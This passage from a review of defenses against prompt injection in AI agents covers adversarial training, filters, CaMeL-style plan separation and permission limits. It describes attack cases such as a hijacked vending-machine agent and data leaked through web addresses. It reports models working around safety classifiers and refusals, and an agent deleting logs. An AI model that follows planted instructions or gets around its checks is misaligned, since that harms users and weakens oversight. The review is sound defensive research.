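On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents, the model's score rose from 44% to 100%. On another public test that includes prompt injection, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bounty for success, and let them revise their attacks without limit. They beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Most tasks tested whether the model kept simple rules, not how it worked with tools, so 11.7% is not a rate for hijacked agents. But the result does show that the training left weaknesses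 persistent people could find, despite the perfect score on OpenAI's fixed test.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that also learns. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defending models, which improved alongside it. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they gained nothing by refusing to work. As the defenders got better, GPT-Red had to find stronger or more varied attacks.

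OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The company had already used weaker attackers to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3. In December 2025, it described an automated attacker for its Atlas browser, also built with reinforcement learning.

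An early version of GPT-Red found a new family of direct attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time on GPT-Red's direct attacks as a whole.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live product, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely matched the real agent, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and testers were still trying out new safeguards in July 2026. The experiment supports the worry that a competent attacker would rehearse on a copy of the target, though few criminals would have such a good copy.

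OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so that criminals can't use it. This seems sensible, but outsiders therefore can't check how effective its attacks are.

### How much of the improvement carries over

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of indirect prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

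These tests come from the same GPT-Red approach that supplied the training, so they probably overstate how well the training protects against other attacks. On Gray Swan's competition benchmark, where other people wrote the attacks, the attack success rate over fifteen attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Those figures cover fifteen attempts and OpenAI's cover one, so they aren't directly comparable. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's internal rates would imply a 44% chance of at least one success in fifteen against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 3% chance against GPT-6 Astra, which is still a 14-fold reduction. Real attempts aren't independent, and the two tests differ in other ways, including the safeguards in use. Even so, the gap between that and the threefold reduction on other people's attacks is large enough to suggest that part of the improvement is specific to the kinds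 of attack that GPT-Red writes, though a threefold reduction is still valuable.

### Two filters around the model

Anthropic's injection probe checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flags content that looks like a planted instruction. Its action classifier checks the tool calls the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. If a stranger emailed the assistant an instruction to forward a login code, the probe could flag the email and the classifier could block the forwarding. Auto mode, now the default way of handling permissions in Claude Code, uses both.

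Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the two layers independently, but their mistakes are probably related. A message that the probe passes as normal business may well lead to an action that the classifier also passes. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. More would get through if the layers tended to miss the same attacks.

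Anthropic tested the probes with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it without further training on the same scenarios against the newer ones. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer and on more varied attacks.

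Anthropic reports two success rates. The attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker who succeeded exactly once in each of the 40 scenarios would have an attempt rate of 0.5% but a scenario rate of 100%.

These are the September 2026 results for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with Fable 5.2:

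| Test | Attempts that succeeded, no filters | Scenarios broken, no filters | Filters added | Attempts that succeeded, with filters | Scenarios broken, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | Probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | Probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | Probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
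| Browser use, fixed attacks | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | Probes and action classifier | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes stopped a little over three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, which greatly reduces the chances of an attacker with only one try. But they hardly helped when the stronger attacker could try 200 times. It still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection with each attempt. That is a good reason not to treat 12.80% as a forecast, but these limits matter less when attackers can practise privately on their own accounts.

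The computer-use result is almost no evidence of how well the probes work, because only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without them. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded more often in the same test, and the probes cut their success rate only from 2.50% to 1.93%.

The browser test, which gave the best-looking result, was easier in one respect because nobody adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1 or to the filters. Anthropic developed the attacks by testing them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them. Anthropic also tested the two filters only as a pair here, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The product, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so no customer has the setup that produced the 2.64% figure.

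The probes helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut Opus 5's attempt rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Sonnet 5's only from 19.47% to 15.76%. One possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resisted the cruder attacks, and those subtle enough to get past it also got past the probes. If so, adding a filter to a robust model helps less than the filter's results on weaker models would suggest.

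How well an action classifier works also depends on how the agent reacts to being blocked. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model similarly reviews certain commands. In OpenAI's tests, which began just after this reviewer had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time, usually by retrying something similar. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training had finished. In Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 very rarely worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. A hijacked agent that did this would be bypassing safeguards on the attacker's behalf.

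### When one safeguard weakens another

The table does not show that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, which is meant to stop misuse by the user, passed many of the requests to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. An older model that takes over in this way still works with the user's files and tools, and may be easier to hijack.

In the test of Fable 5.1 with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Since the overall success rate was 56.87%, attacks on Opus 4.8 must have worked roughly nine times in ten. Sending requests to the fallback model, a safeguard against misuse by the user, had made these attacks more likely to succeed.

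The results were similar with the earlier attacker. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also passed requests to an older model, but the stronger attacker succeeded against those two models directly as well.

These results don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack. The classifier sent the requests that looked most like cyberattacks to the fallback model. These may have included the most dangerous scenarios or the most effective attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Shade's training against earlier Claude models could also have given it an advantage against Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched off.

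The effect also varied between tests. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a fallback, 20 through Opus 4.8 and one through Opus 5. The other eight succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. About 16% of attempts involved a fallback, so roughly 12% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 1% of the rest. In computer use, one of the two successes came through the fallback, and on Gray Swan's competition benchmark the fallback made no noticeable difference. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blogger's account of the release, paddo (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

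Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. One alternative is to stop a flagged task instead of passing it to a fallback model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal after a flag, unless they chose to retry the request on Opus 4.8. Stopping the task prevents the fallback model from following an instruction planted in the request, but it also stops the user's legitimate work. Another option is a fallback model that resists prompt injection as well as the main model does, though one may be hard to find if the main model is the newest.

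Users may not notice the change of model either. Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 in a separate log and not in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. A company that chose Fable 5 for its security scores would have had to do the same to find out how often Fable 5 was answering.

### Why filters miss plausible messages

The probes check for content that resembles a planted instruction. But the most advanced attacks look like ordinary requests from a colleague, so a filter can recognise them only by detecting that the requests are deceptive. For this reason, OpenAI doubts that filtering can be the main defence.

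Suppose an email thanks the user for a meeting last week and asks the assistant to send a new employee's details to an address it gives for the company's compliance system. An honest message may have the same wording. Whether the email is an attack depends on whether the meeting took place, whether the company has such a system, and whether the address belongs to it. A filter given only the email can't check any of this. A stricter filter would catch more of these attacks only by also blocking real requests from colleagues.

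Anthropic's results fit this argument fairly well. The probes caught most of the successful attempts in coding, so filtering helps, but the attacker still got through in nearly every scenario. An action classifier has some advantage because it can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a summary, sending an employee's details anywhere is suspicious, however politely the email requested it. But if the user asked the assistant to handle all routine requests, the classifier is as uncertain as the probe.

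### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers have overcome many published defences that had near-perfect scores on static tests, and Anthropic warns that relying on fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. In its own coding tests, a stronger version of the Shade attacker reversed the ranking of two models on the same 40 scenarios. Against the earlier version, Opus 5 seemed much safer than Fable 5.1, with an attempt rate of 2.68% compared with 9.26%. Against the stronger version, the rates were 90.93% for Opus 5 and 56.87% for Fable 5.1.

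A static test, which uses fixed attacks, can also make a useful filter look useless. Guo and colleagues tried adding an output monitor, a second copy of the model that reads the conversation and judges whether the response respects the ranking of instructions. On fixed attacks, the filters they tried made the trained model little more resistant, and some made it less resistant. The filters also reduced its performance on other work.

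The researchers then trained an attacking model to beat their defended model. Its success rate rose steadily during training, but much more slowly when the monitor was in place. The paid attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with the monitor, compared with 11.7% without it. The monitor probably helped because these attackers had to find a message that both fooled the model and produced a response the monitor would accept. Most of the fixed attacks already failed without the monitor, so adding it made little difference.

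These results count every flagged response as a failed attack. They don't show how often the monitor would have flagged an honest one.

### False alarms and cost

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary messages, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an email service handles ten million messages, of which 100 contain planted instructions. A probe that caught 78 of the attacks and wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Users may never notice alarms that only make the agent more careful, but many will look for a way to switch the probe off if alarms stop their tasks.

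Anthropic's results for the probes cover only attacks, so they don't show how often the probes raise false alarms. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. That is a noticeable loss for programmers doing harmless work. The same kind of error sends harmless work to the fallback model, so reducing false alarms could make the agent more secure as well as more useful.

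Training can avoid some of these interruptions because the model considers the message together with the task. OpenAI tested whether models trained with GPT-Red refused needlessly or lost ability. It reports that their normal capabilities were unaffected but gives no figures. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues measured a small decline in conversation quality.

Filters also use computing power every time the agent works, whereas training uses it once per model. A monitor like the one Guo and colleagues tested has to read the whole conversation again. Another of their methods generates four responses and has a second model choose the best, which takes even more computing power. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misbehaviour, and says this takes significant computing power. A large company may accept the expense, but a small developer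 building an agent on a cheap model may not.

### Developers testing their own products

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the agents. The companies choose the scenarios, decide what counts as a success and can stop testing when the results look good. In the browser test, Anthropic itself rated every successful attack as low severity.

Self-testing has advantages. Only the developer can easily switch a filter off or see which model answered each request, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the fallback problem without that access. Anthropic also published the finding, although it makes two of its own safeguards look badly coordinated. To look better, the company could have reported the competition benchmark, where Fable 5.1 did best, and left out the coding tests.

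Outside testers make mistakes too. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests it had labelled as running Claude models without extended reasoning had actually run with it, because Anthropic had changed the default setting. Reasoning can have a large effect. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without. A customer who relied on the mislabelled figures could have switched reasoning off to save money and lost much more protection than they expected.

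## Tests of limits on what a deceived agent can do

Training and filters make an agent harder to deceive, but some attacks still get through. A developer can also limit the damage a deceived agent can do, as an employer does by capping the refunds a customer-service worker can give. OpenAI made that comparison in March 2026, and advises developers to place an agent under the same controls as a person in the same job. It expects the most intelligent models to resist deception better than people do, but says that using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable.

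A refund cap limits how much money an attacker can take, but some harms don't depend on quantity. An assistant limited to one email a day can still send an attacker a login code. To protect secrets, a limit has to control where the assistant can send information.

### Checking web addresses before the agent opens them

ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url for a common kind of leak, in which an agent sends out private information as part of a web address. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search that also includes the fact that the user lives in London. If an attacker gets an agent to open an address containing a private detail, the attacker can read that detail in the website's records. The user may notice nothing, because the agent may only be loading an image. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both got data out through web requests.

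OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. A trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, which a separate program compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address an attacker invented to carry a user's login code is very unlikely to be there. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another way or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

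The check covers only information inside web addresses. It doesn't verify that a page is truthful, and it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the same login code. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by an outside researcher, adds that small amounts of information could still leak and that some OpenAI developers might not know to use the check in new features. Users lose some convenience because ChatGPT asks them about every link to a site that has opted out of the index. OpenAI's announcements don't give figures for how many leaks the check stops or how often it interrupts people.

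### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts every tool call an agent makes. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. One model plans without seeing untrusted content, while the other reads that content but has no tools (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

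Suppose a user tells an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting. The shared meeting notes, which other people can edit, contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
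2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them where the planning model can't see them.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the reading model, which returns the address and the document's name in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, for example, and only certain colleagues may read the document.
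5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy that the developer wrote, such as a rule that documents can go only to people who may read them. If Bob's address fails the check, the interpreter can block the email or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

An attacker who adds "delete the user's files" to the notes achieves nothing, because the program has no step for deleting files. If the attacker instead replaced Bob's address with another one, the program would run as planned and send the document to the wrong person, unless the policy in step 5 stopped it. If the attacker changed the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the email would pass the policy and Bob would get the wrong file.

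The policy can also block honest requests. Bob may have asked for the document because he doesn't have access to it yet. The interpreter can't use the labels to distinguish that case from an attack, so the user has to decide.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. The agent's choice and order of tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted content can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. Policies then restrict what data each call may use. Without policies, a CaMeL agent still has control-flow integrity, but it would send Bob's document to the attacker's address.

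Tool descriptions count as trusted information here, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the attack on WhatsApp users, in which a malicious tool's description misled the agent.

The labels also have to be right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, proves that in a correctly labelled system, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that the system treats as trusted. But they found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of the ways one value can depend on another. For example, a program might mark a message "not urgent" and change this only if an email says otherwise. If the email doesn't, the mark can keep its trusted label, even though it depended on the email's contents. Garby and colleagues also found that information can leak when CaMeL retries a plan that a policy has blocked. Customers would be exposed to both faults, even though they are in the software rather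 than the idea behind it.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

Many products now have a coordinating agent that passes jobs to specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent's program put the summary, including the planted instruction, into the sentence it passed to a notification agent. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user and planned an extra email.

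The multi-CaMeL paper proves that this weakness exists in any such system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can freely use one another's results. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planning model can't see. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

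To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents. The ordinary tasks stayed about as hard as before, with unprotected agents completing 71.7% of them on average, compared with 71.0% in the original. Each rate below comes from 949 attacks:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
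| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers applied CaMeL to individual agents, every attack that got past it crossed from one agent to another. They used no policies, so they tested only the protection that comes from fixing the plan.

OpenAI's GPT-Red could break GPT-5.5, so the model's 0.0% attack success rate without CaMeL doesn't mean it was immune. Flash Lite's low rate probably has a different cause. It completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, and a model that often fails at its user's requests may also fail at the attacker's.

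The zeros matter less for CaMeL than they would for a filter, whose score is evidence about attacks like the ones tested. CaMeL's protection against added steps comes from its design, so the test mainly checks that the software follows that design.

### What the separation costs

These limits also prevent the agent from doing some legitimate work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system completed 59 but let some attacks through. Its developers had an interest in their system comparing well, and their adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

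Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. The researchers first had to document exactly what every tool returns, because the planning model writes its program without seeing any results.

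Most of the failures happened because the planner fixed its plan too early. If Bob's meeting notes mention two versions of the document, an ordinary agent can open both and compare them, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its plan already allowed for more than one version. Sometimes a specialised agent couldn't find data for the period requested and returned data for a different one, and the coordinating program continued as though the data were correct.

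CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through an agent's plan before anything runs and sends any path that breaks a rule back to the planner for repair. If a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network, CaMeL would detect that a plan lacks the approval step only on reaching the disconnection, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT would catch the omission before the analysis began. However, CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it allows for loops repeating in ways they never would in practice.

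Agents that operate a screen are the hardest case, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The best result they report is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 62 of the 109 tasks it could do unprotected (57%), counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, it completed 31 (28%).

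Attackers could still steer the agent along branches the planner had written. Most plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried having other models check what the reading model reported, but both of their attacks got past these checks. A policy is little help here because the same click action could close a notice or buy a car.

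### Simpler limits

Developers can restrict an agent without rebuilding it around two models. They often combine several of these limits:

| Limit | What it restricts | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Steps the agent can take after reading untrusted content | Put false information into permitted steps | The agent's ability to react to what it finds |
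| Rule of Two | Dangerous combinations of abilities | Cause harm that needs only two of the abilities | Unsupervised work on tasks that need all three |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Which accounts and files the agent can use, and for how long | Misuse that access before it expires | Tasks that need access nobody foresaw |
| Isolated workspace | Contact with the network and the rest of the computer | Corrupt the work inside | Easy use of outside tools and data |
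| Learned access policy | Actions unlike those in past use | Stay within familiar patterns | Unusual but legitimate requests |

The fixed plan is one of the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who accept the loss of flexibility as part of the design.

Meta's Rule of Two, discussed in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), lets an agent without human supervision have at most two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the last ability also includes changes such as deleting files. The rule is easy to apply, but it still allows an assistant with the first two abilities to give its user a false summary of an email. An assistant that reads and answers a private inbox has all three, so the rule requires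 a person to supervise it.

Some test evidence supports narrow permissions. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent can use and with what inputs. In SecureClaw's comparison, an agent with Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as with CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded. Making credentials expire quickly is a separate precaution that does little against a hijacked agent that sends out a file within seconds, but it makes stolen credentials less useful. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI key for about three weeks. If keys had expired daily, they would have had to keep stealing new ones.

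Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolated workspaces safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Cutting off a coding agent's network access stops it from sending out the company's source code, but also from downloading software libraries. Isolation also doesn't protect against harmful code once it leaves the workspace. If a planted instruction makes the agent add a backdoor to a program, a developer who installs that program elsewhere installs the backdoor too.

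*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) tried learning rules from normal use, because writing them by hand takes time. The system recorded how two applications, a research assistant and an IT support tool, each handled 60 legitimate requests. It logged the order in which the agents used tools, the usual form of the inputs and the time of day, then blocked anything that didn't fit those patterns. It caught 18 of 20 bad requests and wrongly refused 8 of 80 legitimate ones. Another six legitimate requests failed because the model made mistakes, such as inventing file names, which the system also flagged.

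With only 20 bad requests tested, the true share that the system misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. No one adapted an attack to the learned rules, which can allow more than they appear to. Abaev and colleagues describe one example as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but the rule as printed also accepts text files elsewhere if the path contains no spaces. The method also has trouble with free text. It can learn that reports usually go to company addresses, but it can't determine from a report's wording whether the contents are true.

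### Whether people notice dangerous requests

Most of these designs leave the difficult cases to a person, so they depend on that person paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command.

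Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, whose classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was making auto mode the default. It didn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the study. Even so, routine approval could be a strong safeguard only if the testers were very unrepresentative of ordinary users.

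A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users who have to approve every command can't start a long task and walk away, which is much of the reason for using an agent.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some must be rejecting a plan because they want the work done differently, so this doesn't show that they would notice an attack. But it suggests asking people fewer, more important questions. Designs like CaMeL make this possible because the whole plan exists before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote.

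### Official advice

The fullest government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the US and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, separate environments for high-risk agents, and logs that an agent can't change. In one of their examples, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it wide access to the file system. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. An agent with permission only to install updates couldn't have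 deleted them.

The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They would require approval where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. This fits Anthropic's evidence better than requiring approval for every command, though a person who sees few requests could still approve a bad one.

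Taken literally, the advice would rule out many popular products, because private inboxes and company source code are sensitive. But the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's freedom in stages and reducing it after failures. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses.

The guidance is based on expert judgement and reports no tests of its recommendations. The agencies acknowledge that current methods of evaluating agents can miss critical problems. Their caution is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but an organisation can't learn from the guidance how much safer each measure would make it.

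### Whether a limited agent can do open-ended work

The main objection to these limits is that people want agents for work they can't specify in advance. Someone who asks an agent to find out why sales fell doesn't know which files it will need to open. Most of CaMeL's failures in the tests came from plans that couldn't adapt to new information, which gives this objection considerable support.

Defenders of limits reply that an agent doesn't need the same limits for every task. An email assistant could lose its sending tool while summarising mail, then get it back to answer the landlord, but with permission to send only to the landlord. For a vague request such as "deal with the routine messages", it could write drafts for the user to send. People already work this way to some extent. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but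 approves actions himself when the work affects other teams.

The evidence for this reply is weaker. CaMeL reduced the usefulness of stronger models less, which suggests that better planners will make strict limits more practical, and Progent's results show that looser rules can preserve more of an agent's usefulness. But these experiments kept the same kind of protection throughout. They didn't test how well a system can choose the right limits for each new task, or whether an attacker can influence that choice. The safest time to choose is before the agent reads any untrusted content, when only the user's request is available. For open-ended work, that request often has too little detail to determine what the agent will need.
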